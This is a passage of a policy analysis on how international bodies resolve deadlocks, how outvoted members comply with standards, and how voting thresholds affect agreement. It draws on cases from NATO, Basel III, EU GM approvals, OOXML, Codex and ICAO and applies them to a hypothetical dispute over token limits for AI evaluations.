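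This method has narrow uses. It worked against France because a suitable committee without France already existed and France agreed to the move. It would not have worked against Belgium, which sat on both bodies. In 1992 the allies had moved a decision the other way, from the Defence Planning Committee to the Council, because France wanted to help enforce an arms embargo in the Adriatic.

The Congressional Research Service also described a more permanent version, which some in NATO favoured. The Council would give an operation its general approval, and a "committee of contributors", made up of the governments willing to join, would then work out the details. Some officials replied that small allies might still insist on a decision by the whole Council, because the operation would use aircraft and intelligence that belonged to all the allies. Countries A and B would meet the same objection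 if they excluded C from the committee that set a token limit and then expected C to apply it.

### Central bankers meet halfway

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for banks. In 2017 it consisted of 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its *Charter*, the committee decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. For major decisions it seeks the endorsement of its oversight body, the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision. The group's members run the institutions whose deputies and department heads sit on the committee.

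The 2017 dispute was about how far large banks could rely on their own models of risk. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank's own model may give a much lower total than the regulators' standard method, and an output floor limits the difference.

Suppose the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives $60 billion. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. If it must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs $7.25 billion instead of $6 billion.

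The United States wanted a floor of 75% and European countries wanted 70%, according to Thompson and Chon (2017). For the bank in the example, the difference was half a billion dollars. BusinessMirror cited an analyst's estimate that even a 72.5% floor would raise the combined risk-weighted assets of Europe's 40 largest banks by 14%.

The committee failed to reach agreement in Chile in late 2016, as Fortune (2017) reported. The governors and supervisors postponed a review of the package planned for early January because the committee had not finished the calibration. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III reforms* (2017) gave no new date, only an expectation that the work would be complete "in the near future". The work took another 11 months. The charter contains no deadline for the oversight body and no default outcome. Without an agreement, the existing rules would have continued,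 which suited the governments that opposed the floor.

Germany gave way before the senior body met. *Germany reluctantly backs compromise on new global bank rules* (Canepa, 2017) reported on 14 November that German regulators would accept 72.5%. Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called this "anything but a desired result", but thought a difference of 2.5 percentage points did not justify failure.

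On 7 December the governors and supervisors endorsed a floor of 72.5%, as the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) records. The figure is halfway between the American and European positions. BaFin (2017), the German financial regulator, said the senior body had settled the last unresolved issue at that meeting.

The institutions were the same and no published rule let the governors outvote anyone, so it was the governors' greater authority that helped. They could approve a whole package and promise to carry it out. Germany disliked the floor, but its banks kept the right to use their own models for many portfolios, and it won recognition for the low losses in its property lending. The president of the Bundesbank called the members' commitment to full and timely implementation crucial to Germany's approval. American regulators were still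 trying to implement the package in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

The senior meeting was probably only partly responsible for the agreement. Germany had accepted the number more than three weeks earlier, so the governors confirmed a bargain that was already well advanced. Still, bringing a failed ten-year project to that meeting would have been embarrassing, which may have encouraged the earlier concessions.

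### An appeal committee that gets stuck too

Before a GM crop can enter the EU market, the European Food Safety Authority assesses its safety and the European Commission drafts a decision. The draft then goes to a standing committee. Such committees consist of member state representatives, are chaired by the Commission, and can deliver a positive opinion, a negative opinion or no opinion (European Commission, 2024).

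A positive or negative opinion requires a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches it, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission can refer the draft to an appeal committee.

The appeal committee represents the same member states and uses the same voting rule as the committee that deadlocked. A government may send someone more senior, but that person will usually bring the same national position. The appeal committee is therefore likely to produce another "no opinion".

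This happened with a herbicide-tolerant cotton called GHB119 when the EU had 28 members. The standing committee delivered no opinion. In the appeal committee, 12 countries voted in favour, 15 voted against and one abstained, according to Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament. A simple majority would have rejected the crop, but a qualified majority required at least 55% of the countries, or 16, so the opponents were one country short regardless of their populations.

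In a similar case involving another GM product, the appeal committee failed to reach a qualified majority either way on 29 May 2024. The decision then passed to the Commission, which adopted it on 2 July, 34 days later (European Commission, 2025). In a notice about GM maize, the Commission said it was legally obliged to decide after both committees had failed to reach a qualified majority (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

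The first referral, to the appeal committee, accomplished very little. The default outcome ended the deadlock by passing the question to the Commission, which could act without a qualified majority of member states. An organisation that copied only the appeal committee would therefore lack a working way to resolve deadlocks.

Because the Commission decides when member states deadlock, a government that expects it to authorise a crop can vote against the crop or abstain, and leave the Commission to take the blame. Greens/EFA called for a more democratic and accountable procedure, pointing out that most member states had opposed GM crops in many votes. The Commission replied to the Parliament that it had followed every step set by the EU's legislators, and that its decision agreed with the Food Safety Authority's scientific opinion. Both descriptions are accurate, since the procedure allows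 15 of 28 governments to oppose a product without being able to reject it.

### Four appeals against a document format

The dispute over Office Open XML differs from the others because the lower body had reached a decision, which four countries wanted a higher body to overturn.

Microsoft's format failed its first vote among national standards bodies in 2007, held under a fast-track procedure. It needed support from two-thirds of the P-members that voted and got 53%. The voters also sent 3,500 comments, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to resolve them. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft passed. ISO (2008) reported that by the end of March, support among P-members had risen to 75% and negative votes had fallen to 14% of the total.

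Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed by the deadline of 2 June. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) contains their letters and a memo from the chief executives of ISO and IEC. South Africa complained that the Geneva meeting had discussed only 67 of 1,027 proposed responses to comments and approved most of the rest by blanket voting. Venezuela complained that members had far too much to analyse in far too little time. The published standard has 7,228 pages, according to ISO.

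The chief executives recommended dropping all four appeals. They pointed out that the delegates in Geneva had themselves approved the voting method, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions. They considered it up to the national bodies to decide whether there had been enough time and whether the draft was ready for a fast track, and the national bodies had done so by voting. The technical boards therefore had to judge only how the process was conducted, not whether the format was good.

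For each appeal, the boards could either drop it or set up a conciliation panel. Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008) gives the votes of the 15 members of IEC's board on the first option:

| Appeal by | For dropping it | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| South Africa | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Venezuela | 9 | 3 | 3 |

On 15 August, ISO and IEC announced that no appeal had won the two-thirds support needed to proceed. Their statement, reproduced in Updegrove's *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008), cleared OOXML for publication, subject to any further appeal.

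That threshold made the appeals hard to win. Twelve members of IEC's board voted for or against, so an appeal needed eight supporters to reach a panel. A majority of seven to five in favour of hearing Brazil's case would not have been enough. The boards had more authority and far fewer members than the committee below them, but neither difference seems to have decided the outcome. National bodies had ended the original deadlock in March by changing their votes, and the appeals then faced a rule that favoured the existing decision by default.

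This default made sense because any standard that passes a vote will have some opponents, and four of them should not be able to block its publication indefinitely. But the appellants never got the conciliation panel that would have examined their complaints with them. Soon afterwards, state IT organisations from six countries, including three of the four appellants, declared that they would no longer automatically consider ISO/IEC standards for government use. They specifically criticised the lack of a conciliation panel in their declaration, which is printed in Updegrove's *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration* (2008).

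### When a technical question becomes a bargain

The Basel dispute is the best example for critics of referral. Senior people have less time for technical detail than the experts below them, and more issues on which they can trade concessions. In autumn 2017, France's finance minister publicly described the talks as a "negotiation led by central banks" and repeated that new rules should not cause major increases in capital requirements. The 72.5% floor was halfway between two positions, and nobody appears to have produced a calculation showing that it was the safest or most efficient level.

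If ministers settled the token limit in the same way, they would choose 26.25 million, the midpoint between A's 50 million and C's 2.5 million. That is less than any model needed to finish AISI's simulated network attack. A would fail to measure the most that models can do, and C would lose its comparison with earlier results, yet both could describe the limit at home as a fair compromise.

Critics also worry that referral rewards members for holding out. A member that expects better terms from ministers than from experts has little reason to settle with the experts. The first proposal for the bank floor went as high as 90%, and the final figure was far lower. A draft compromise described by Agence Europe would have phased the floor in from 2021 to 2025, but the final deal phased it in from 2022 to 2027. In the ACPR's *Finalisation des réformes « Bâle III »* (2017), the head of the French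 banking supervisor called the agreement the best possible for France and for Europe.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The 90% figure was an opening proposal, and the committee might have lowered it anyway after studying its effects. The Americans were also holding out, for 75%, and had to move too. The size of the floor was also partly a political choice. A higher floor protects against overoptimistic models but may make banks lend less, and governments can reasonably disagree about how much lending to give up for safety.

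The token limit is similar. Ministers can't improve on the experts' measurements of what models do with more tokens, but it makes sense for a more senior body to choose between A's priorities and C's. The critics are right to object to the midpoint, because it ignores what the experts know. Experts could keep ministers from choosing it by sending them two or three workable options instead of a range of numbers.

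### Do deadlines and defaults help?

Defenders of referral can reply that holding out benefits a member only when delay does it little harm. If everyone knows when the senior body must decide, and what will happen if it doesn't, a member gains much less by waiting.

The four disputes partly support the idea that referrals end sooner when they have a deadline and a default result. The Basel Committee's oversight body had neither, and its dispute took longest. The ISO/IEC appeals had a closing date, a ballot due by 4 August and a known result if support fell short, and they ended in less than three months. In the EU case, the Commission acted within five weeks of the second deadlock. But the cases differ in too many other ways for the times to prove much. Agreeing on a bank-capital package is harder than ruling on an appeal, and NATO, which had no formal deadline, moved fastest because a war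 was about to begin next to Turkey.

A default also affects the content of the agreement. Suppose A, B and C refer their dispute to a senior body on which each has one vote and two votes are enough to pass a proposal. B wants a limit of 10 million tokens and judges other limits by their ratio to it. A writes the proposal, and the others can only accept or reject it.

| Default if the proposal fails | How far the default is from B's 10 million | Highest limit B will accept |
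|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 4 times too low | 40 million |
| 5 million | 2 times too low | 20 million |
| 10 million | Exactly right | 10 million |

B wants 10 million, but if the default is C's preferred 2.5 million, A can win B's vote for a proposal of just under 40 million, which is close to what A wanted. If the default were 50 million and C wrote the proposal, B would accept C's 2.5 million, because that is four times too low while the default is five times too high. A default that the deciding member dislikes thus gives power to whoever writes the proposal.

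Real negotiators can make counteroffers, so they would seldom reach such extreme results. The example still gives members a reason to decide, before any dispute begins, what the default is and who may put a proposal to the senior body. Once they know which number each country wants, they will argue about the default as hard as about the limit.

Requiring results at both 50 million and 2.5 million tokens until the senior body decides would give both A and C the measurement they want. The tests at 2.5 million would add little to the cost. This default still slightly favours A, because A would already have its 50-million-token results from everyone, while C would be paying for a test it had opposed. Only C would then have a reason to ask for a quick decision.

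## Do overruled members apply the standard?

A senior body can settle on 50 million tokens, but C's institute still has to run the tests. C could test with less effort than it promised, or keep its old limit and accept the criticism. Two international bodies that adopt standards by vote provide some evidence of what governments do when they are overruled. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards for the United Nations, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for air travel.

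### A pork standard that passed by two votes

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner meat. Exporters including the United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set maximum residue limits, which cap how much of the drug may remain in meat. The opponents included the EU, China, India and Russia (Council of the European Union, 2012). Codex does not deal with authorisation, so its limits do not oblige a country to let its farmers use a drug (UN News, 2012). But Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out that an official limit would make it easier to challenge zero-tolerance import rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

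The EU and China opposed the limits for different reasons. In 2007 the EU told the Codex committee on veterinary drugs that it could not support them because EU law banned the use of such drugs to promote growth. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, notes that the committee advanced the draft anyway because the objection did not rest on scientific evidence. The EU then blocked the draft in the full Commission. China's objection was more technical. *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012), a Taiwanese newspaper article, reports that Chinese studies had found residues above the proposed limits in muscle, liver, kidneys and lungs, and that people in China regularly eat the organs.

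A mediation group met several times without reaching consensus, according to a University of Reading record of the 2011 session. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes three ballots. Members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and by 69 to 67 to adopt them. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) confirms the final count and adds that seven members abstained.

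The limits for pigs and cattle were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. Codex's scientific advisers were still working on a limit for lungs, so the vote did not address part of China's objection.

The EU and eight other countries "expressed their reservation", in USDA's words. At Codex, a reservation records disagreement but gives the objector no special exemption, so it is closer to a published dissent at the IASB than to a treaty reservation. The EU still expresses reservations. It did so over two mineral oils at the Commission's 49th session, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The United States was pleased with the ractopamine result but said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus.

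### What the losers did next

The EU kept its ban on the drug ractopamine and on meat from animals treated with it. It argued that a standard has to be universally accepted to be universally applicable, according to *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) on the pig-industry website 3tres3. In October, EU ministers adopted conclusions regretting the narrow vote (3tres3, 2012).

An earlier draft of those conclusions, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), asked the European Commission to ensure that exporting countries kept a separate production chain free of ractopamine. It also proposed that Codex could drop drafts early when consensus looked impossible, or suspend them just before adoption until members agreed. Some delegations wanted any vote to require a large majority. Each of these procedural changes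 would have made it easier for a minority to block later standards.

Russia went further and in December 2012 began to require tests and certificates showing that US beef and pork contained no ractopamine. USTR (2012), the US trade representative's office, objected that Russia had promised, when it joined the WTO, to use international standards unless a risk assessment justified stricter ones. By 11 February 2013 Russia had suspended all imports of US meat, according to USTR's *Statement by U.S. Trade Representative Ron Kirk and U.S. Agriculture Secretary* (2013). The Moscow Times' *Canadian Pork Firms Plan Russian Compliance* (2012) reports that Canadian exporters adapted by testing all pork bound for Russia, their second-biggest market by volume, from 7 December.

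In its review of 2025, USTR still listed Russia's zero-tolerance rule, along with a Russian risk assessment it considered doubtful. By then the rule hardly mattered to American farmers, because Russia had banned most US food since 2014.

Each shipment of US pork to China needs a certificate showing that it is free of ractopamine, and American producers have to keep this pork separate all the way from the farm to the cold store. In the 2020 Phase One trade agreement, China promised to conduct a risk assessment of ractopamine "as soon as possible without undue delay" (quoted in National Pork Producers Council, 2025). In July 2026 the council, an American industry group, complained that China had still not completed it (National Pork Producers Council, 2026).

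Fourteen years after the vote, exporters from the countries that won it still follow the overruled countries' rule when selling to them. China bought $857 million of US pork and offal in 2025, and the industry says no other market could replace China for offal. A country with many customers for AI models would have similar power to require that models pass its own test before being sold there.

Governments had not promised in advance to apply Codex limits they voted against, so Codex is an imperfect guide to a rule that requires that promise. The complaints about Russia and China also come from American officials and producers who want to sell meat. Still, a two-vote majority did not change the policies of the EU, China or Russia.

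### Aviation standards and the right to differ

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets outvoted states lawfully decline to apply a standard. Under Article 90, the organisation's Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 of its 36 members can set a standard for all 193 member states unless a majority of those states register their disapproval before it takes effect.

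Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or considers different rules necessary, must notify ICAO immediately. If ICAO amends a standard and the state does not change its own rules to match, it has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells the other states. A notified difference works much like a reservation to a STANAG, and a state can file one whether or not it had a vote. The main exception is the high seas, where ICAO's own rules of the air apply under Article 12.

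Under a similar system, C could keep its limit of 2.5 million tokens but would have to say so within 60 days, so A and B would at least know that its scores were not comparable with theirs.

This works only if states send the notices. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. When a state without such a system sends no notice, it may be complying fully, or nobody may have checked whether it is. Officials with more resources also find the task awkward. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a workshop at which 15 European states discussed practical problems with filing differences and keeping evidence for auditors.

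ICAO's safety auditors also give each state a score for "effective implementation", the percentage of applicable audit questions on which it is satisfactory. The score measures a state's ability to oversee aviation safety, not its compliance with each standard. The average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. In 2024, states scored higher on average for writing rules than for enforcing them.

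| Part of the oversight system | All regions | Western and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Basic aviation law | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Continuing surveillance | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57.1% | 35.7% |

The gap seems to come from a shortage of people and money more than from resistance to the standards. A third of ICAO's members have trouble updating their laws or regulations in time, and the auditors partly blame a lack of qualified staff. A small AI institute could likewise accept the 50-million-token clause in good faith and then lack the staff or money to apply it.

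ICAO (2025) measures compliance with its aviation security standards more directly, and put it at 70.65% at the end of 2024. States have shown some reluctance to be inspected, asking to postpone about 30% of their security audits over three years. But none of these figures separates states that opposed a standard from those that supported it, so we can't tell whether losing a vote makes a state less likely to comply.

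Expensive rules seem to cause particular difficulty. In Aviation Business Journal's *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly*, the airlines' association IATA complains that rules requiring new equipment on aircraft run into slow certification and shortages of parts. States then grant exemptions or adopt national differences, which undermine harmonisation.

### Trade law and the sardine case

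Codex standards are voluntary, but WTO agreements give them legal weight. A food rule based on a Codex standard is presumed lawful, while a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. No government appears to have brought a WTO case over ractopamine, so nobody knows whether the 2012 vote would have been enough to defeat the bans.

For most other goods, Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for their technical regulations. A government may depart from the standard only if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety.

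In 2002, the European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, lost a case under this article. A European regulation let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species of preserved fish, *Sardina pilchardus*. A Codex standard also allowed the name for other species, including Peru's *Sardinops sagax*, if the label added a description such as "Pacific sardines". Peru challenged the regulation, and the European Communities argued, among other things, that Article 2.4 covered only standards that an international body had adopted by consensus.

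The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that argument in *EC–Sardines* because the agreement, according to one of its notes, "covers also documents that are not based on consensus". In 2003 the EU began letting sellers market the Peruvian fish as sardines, provided the label included the scientific name.

A standard can therefore have legal force against a government that voted against it. However, the Appellate Body limited its ruling to this one agreement and left standards bodies free to require consensus. The original panel had found no evidence that Codex adopted the sardine standard without consensus, so the judges never had to enforce a standard that had passed by a narrow vote. Peru also had to prove that the standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve Europe's aims.

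In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body added that an international standard must come from a body open to at least all WTO members on non-discriminatory terms. ISO and IEC could probably meet that condition, but NAAIMES, which has ten members, probably could not unless it opened membership to all WTO members on such terms. The Appellate Body drew on principles for international standards that a WTO committee had adopted in 2000. Those principles also include consensus, and a later panel might give it more weight than it received in the sardine ruling.

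Article 2.4 would only partly cover an AI evaluation method. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it might apply to a medical device that contains an AI model, but probably not to a model that customers use over the internet. A required evaluation might also count as a conformity assessment procedure, the agreement's term for checking whether a product meets requirements. Article 5.4 imposes a similar duty to use international guidance for such procedures, with an explicit exception for national security that a government could easily invoke for tests of hacking or weapons skills.

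Trade law would also do little about a member that wants less testing than the standard requires. Exporters complain about import rules that are stricter than a standard, as American pork producers do. AI companies are unlikely to ask their governments to sue C for testing their models too little, and if C has no mandatory test, Article 2.4 does not oblige it to introduce one. Enforcement has also weakened since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, because a government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

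### Why a loser might follow anyway

Whether C follows a rule it opposed depends largely on what it would gain by being the only one to break it. Suppose the members vote for a common report format that C dislikes. C gains 8 points from being able to compare its results easily with A's and B's, and loses 2 from having to change its software. It is 6 points better off if it follows the standard, even though it would have preferred its own format and no software changes. This is a coordination problem, in which all members gain from using the same method but may disagree about which one.

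Suppose the members also promise to tell one another about dangerous test results. When a country discloses its results, it loses 4 points and each of the other two gains 3.

| Who discloses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B only | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are better off if everyone discloses than if nobody does. But C does even better by keeping quiet while A and B disclose. A and B are then worse off than if they had never started, so they have good reason to stop too. This is a cooperation problem in which a member can gain by breaking its promise, so C might break its promise even if it had voted for the rule.

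The ractopamine limit offered the EU even less, and accepting treated meat would have meant abandoning its own law and upsetting many consumers. Many aviation standards are closer to the report format. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a state falls below the minimum, other countries may refuse its airlines entry.

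A and B could create a similar incentive by sharing their dangerous results only with countries that share theirs. C would then get nothing for withholding its results and 2 points for disclosing them. This would work only if A and B could tell when C was withholding results.

### Which AI clauses would C follow?

C would probably follow a rule about report format, because most of the work is a one-time change to its templates and software, and A and B can easily see whether it has complied. C might not comply if the template also requires information it doesn't want to disclose, such as results with a model's safeguards switched off, since that requirement is a disclosure rule even if it appears in an annex about layout.

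Elicitation effort is harder to classify. The token limit on its own looks like a coordination problem for most governments. The extra cost is modest, and C can still run its old test as well. A country with no major AI company would gain little from producing scores that nobody else can use.

A government whose own companies build leading models, however, has a reason to have its institute test them gently, since they will then look less dangerous and may face fewer restrictions. The institute can do this without changing the token limit. In the network's 2024 pilot, differences in effort accidentally caused a gap on the reading test, and an institute could produce the same kind of gap on purpose. Full logs would show A and B which prompts it used, but not the better ones it never tried. For these governments, elicitation effort therefore counts as costly cooperation.

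For nearly every government, the same is true of disclosing dangerous results. If C finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, reporting it may damage a company at home, reveal a weakness that C's security services would rather keep secret, or give criminals ideas. Most of the benefit goes to other countries, which can prepare for the danger.

C would also have a respectable excuse for silence, because the Canadian institute's proposal lets evaluators withhold dangerous material and the Paris Declaration covers only findings that are not sensitive. The excuse will sometimes be good, since publishing a method for making a weapon would be worse than breaking a rule. A private report to trusted governments would avoid much of that danger, though not the commercial cost. A and B have some chance of noticing what C left out if they can run the same test on the same model, but they have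 to rely on C's account if only C has access to the model before its release.

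## Does removing the veto make agreement faster or better?

If an outvoted country may hide a dangerous result or keep its old token limit, removing its veto has to bring some benefit in return. The obvious benefit is that more drafts pass. It is less certain that they pass sooner or are better.

### How often would a veto stop a draft?

Suppose ten countries vote on drafts, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to any draft, whatever the others do. If one objection stops a draft, it passes only when all ten countries accept it. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the veto stops about 65% of drafts.

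If it takes three objectors to stop a draft, as in an ISO/IEC ballot with ten voters, drafts with one or two objectors also pass.

| Objectors | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9¹⁰ | 34.9% |
| One | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ | 38.7% |
| Two | 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ | 19.4% |
| Three or more | What remains | 7.0% |

There are 10 ways to pick one objector from ten countries and 45 ways to pick two. A rule that requires three objectors to block a draft stops only 7% of drafts.

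In practice, countries tend to object to the same drafts, because some drafts are more controversial than others. Suppose that each country has a 40% chance of objecting to one draft in five, and a 2.5% chance of objecting to the rest. Each country's average chance of objecting is still 10%, but the veto now stops 38% of drafts and the three-objector rule stops 17%. If the ten countries always took the same position, both rules would stop 10%. Three countries that always vote together can block any draft under the three-objector rule, so as a group they have a veto again.

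A country may also object to a draft it could accept, hoping to win a concession. Under a veto, this bluff changes the result whenever the other nine countries accept the draft, which happens 39% of the time in the original example. Under the three-objector rule, it changes the result only when exactly two of the other nine object, which happens 17% of the time. If each country objected twice as often because it had a veto, 89% of drafts would fail at the first vote. Many would pass later, after the bluffers had won their concessions, so the main harm would be delay and a weaker text.

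*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models a public version of this tactic, in which players can declare before each round that they will reject any offer below a threshold they choose. C's minister would do the same by telling parliament that any limit above 2.5 million tokens was unacceptable.

These calculations count all the drafts each rule blocks, good or bad. To judge the rules, members also need to know how much time and effort negotiation takes and how much being overruled would harm them.

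### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two costs of group decisions in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) describes them as external costs, which fall on people who did not agree with the group's decision, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort members spend reaching one.

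The more supporters a rule requires, the lower the external costs (the harm from being outvoted) and the higher the decision-making costs (the time and effort of reaching agreement). Under unanimity nobody is overruled, but the group needs every member's consent, so each member can demand concessions in return. Buchanan and Tullock thought that bargaining costs in large groups "might approach infinity". The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it depends on the subject. A bare majority might be enough to choose a report template, but a rule on disclosing dangerous results should need wider support, because being outvoted would do more harm.

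Hoffer and Niederjohn tested the idea on 17 groups of five people at a university. Before each of nine rounds, a group chose how many yes votes, from one to five, a decision would need. It then had to agree on a point on a grid. The farther the point was from a member's own ideal, the more money that member lost, and the group paid a fee for each vote that its proposer collected.

Participants wanted a threshold of 2.18 votes on average when collecting votes was expensive and losing was cheap, and 3.66 when the reverse was true. They responded to the two costs much as Buchanan and Tullock had predicted. No group ever adopted unanimity, and average earnings fell as thresholds rose. The lower earnings are weaker evidence against strict rules, because they came partly from a fee that the experimenters had set.

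### When is delay worth its cost?

Delay might also improve a standard, if members with the best proposals hold out longest. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat consensus as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Their model works as follows:

1. Two sponsors each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's.
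2. They can't compromise or pay each other, so one of them has to give in.
3. Both benefit from the quality of the winning standard, but the winner benefits more.
4. Each decides how long to hold out, knowing that a later standard is worth less.

A sponsor with a better proposal gains more by winning, but what it gets by giving in depends only on its rival's proposal. It therefore holds out longer than its rival, and the group adopts the better standard.

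The length of the contest depends on vested interest, which Farrell and Simcoe define as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* and *L* are the winner's and loser's benefits from a standard of a given quality. If the two benefit equally, *v* is zero and the weaker sponsor gives in at once. As *v* rises, both sponsors hold out longer.

The contest can also include a neutral referee who can't judge quality and can end it only by tossing a coin. Let *q* be the quality of a proposal whose sponsor is about to give in, and *G*(*q*) the average quality of all proposals at least that good. The referee should keep waiting as long as *G*(*q*) is greater than (1 + *v*)*q*.

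For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so that *G*(*q*) is halfway between *q* and 100. If the winner benefits 1.5 times as much as the loser, *v* is 0.5 and the referee should wait until any sponsor with a proposal below 50 would have given in. The remaining proposals then have an average quality of 75, which is 1.5 times 50.

| Winner's benefit compared with loser's | Quality at which to stop waiting | Chance of a coin toss | Chance of picking the worse proposal |
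|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 50 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 times | 20 | 64% | 32% |

When vested interest is strong, the referee should toss the coin earlier and accept more mistakes, because each further improvement in quality takes too long. For many common distributions of quality there is one best time to toss the coin, but for some others the referee should do it either immediately or never. Farrell and Simcoe also find that sponsors have at least as much reason to improve their proposals when they expect a well-timed coin toss as when the contest can go on forever.

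This supports sending a deadlock to a senior body with a deadline, even if its members know less than the experts. But in the model, both sponsors prefer either proposal to having no standard. Country C would rather have no clause than one that requires 50 million tokens, so it loses nothing by waiting. The dispute is also partly about priorities, and holding out can't reveal which priority is better. Farrell and Simcoe warn that willingness to wait may reflect something other than quality. Small firms are often more eager than large ones for a standard, so a long contest may favour the large firms' proposals.

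### Delay among internet engineers

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) provides evidence on vested interest from the IETF, the internet standards body that relies on rough consensus. It studies drafts submitted to IETF committees from 1993 to 2003, when companies were replacing academics as the main participants.

Commercial drafts might take longer because they are more complicated. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These documents go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same committee, but companies have much less reason to fight over them because nobody has to follow them. If commercial conflict causes delay, it should slow the standards more.

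Simcoe measured commercial participation as the share of a committee's email domains that belonged to companies. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an extra eight months for a typical standard.

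The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same committee. It rose to 12.3 days when he corrected for controversial drafts whose backers might have given up on making them standards. The effect was largest for applications such as instant messaging, where companies were competing to introduce new products.

The IETF's record is good evidence that conflicting interests slow down consensus, but it doesn't show that voting would have been faster, because the IETF used rough consensus throughout. A standard took more than two years even though no participant had a formal veto, so an AI standards group that abolished its veto could still be slow.

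Engineers whose employers have products to protect are in some ways like officials whose countries have AI companies to protect. But a government can ignore a testing standard and carry on testing, while a company that ignores an internet standard may find that its products don't work with anyone else's.

### Why a group without enforcement may need unanimity

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models an organisation that can't force its members to obey a vote. Its members repeatedly decide whether to act together, and each action succeeds only if everyone takes part.

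In one of their examples, a successful action gives each of two members a benefit of 1. It costs a supporter 0.5 and an opponent 1.2. If one member supports the action and the other opposes it, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, so together they are 0.3 better off. Because neither knows which side it will be on in future, both would do well to agree to act whenever at least one of them wants to.

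But the opponent can save 0.2 today by breaking that agreement. Suppose each member is equally likely to support or oppose any action, independently of the other, and that one breach ends their cooperation permanently. The agreement is then worth 0.2 per decision to each member on average. If a member cares half as much about each decision as about the previous one, all future decisions are worth 0.2 to it in total, the same amount it would save by defecting. A less patient member would defect. The two would then be better off requiring unanimity, which is worth only 0.125 per decision but never requires either member to act against its own interests.

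According to Maggi and Morelli, majority rule is more likely to last in organisations that make decisions often and whose members have stable governments and usually want the same things. If members are moderately patient, the best arrangement may be majority rule for minor issues and unanimity for important ones. Payments to outvoted members can make majority rule easier to sustain, but they aren't enough if members care too little about the future.

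Revising a token limit frequently would encourage compliance, because a country that ignored one limit would risk losing out in many later decisions. Disclosure is harder to secure, because a government may care more about keeping one dangerous secret than about all future standards.

The model probably overestimates the damage from a single defection. If one of ten testing institutes ignored the 50-million-token limit, the other nine could still compare their scores with each other.

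### Experiments on voting rules

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the voting rule and keep everything else the same. In *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013), Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg had small groups divide a sum of money that shrank when they failed to agree. Participants rejected more offers and lost more money to delay under unanimity than under majority rule.

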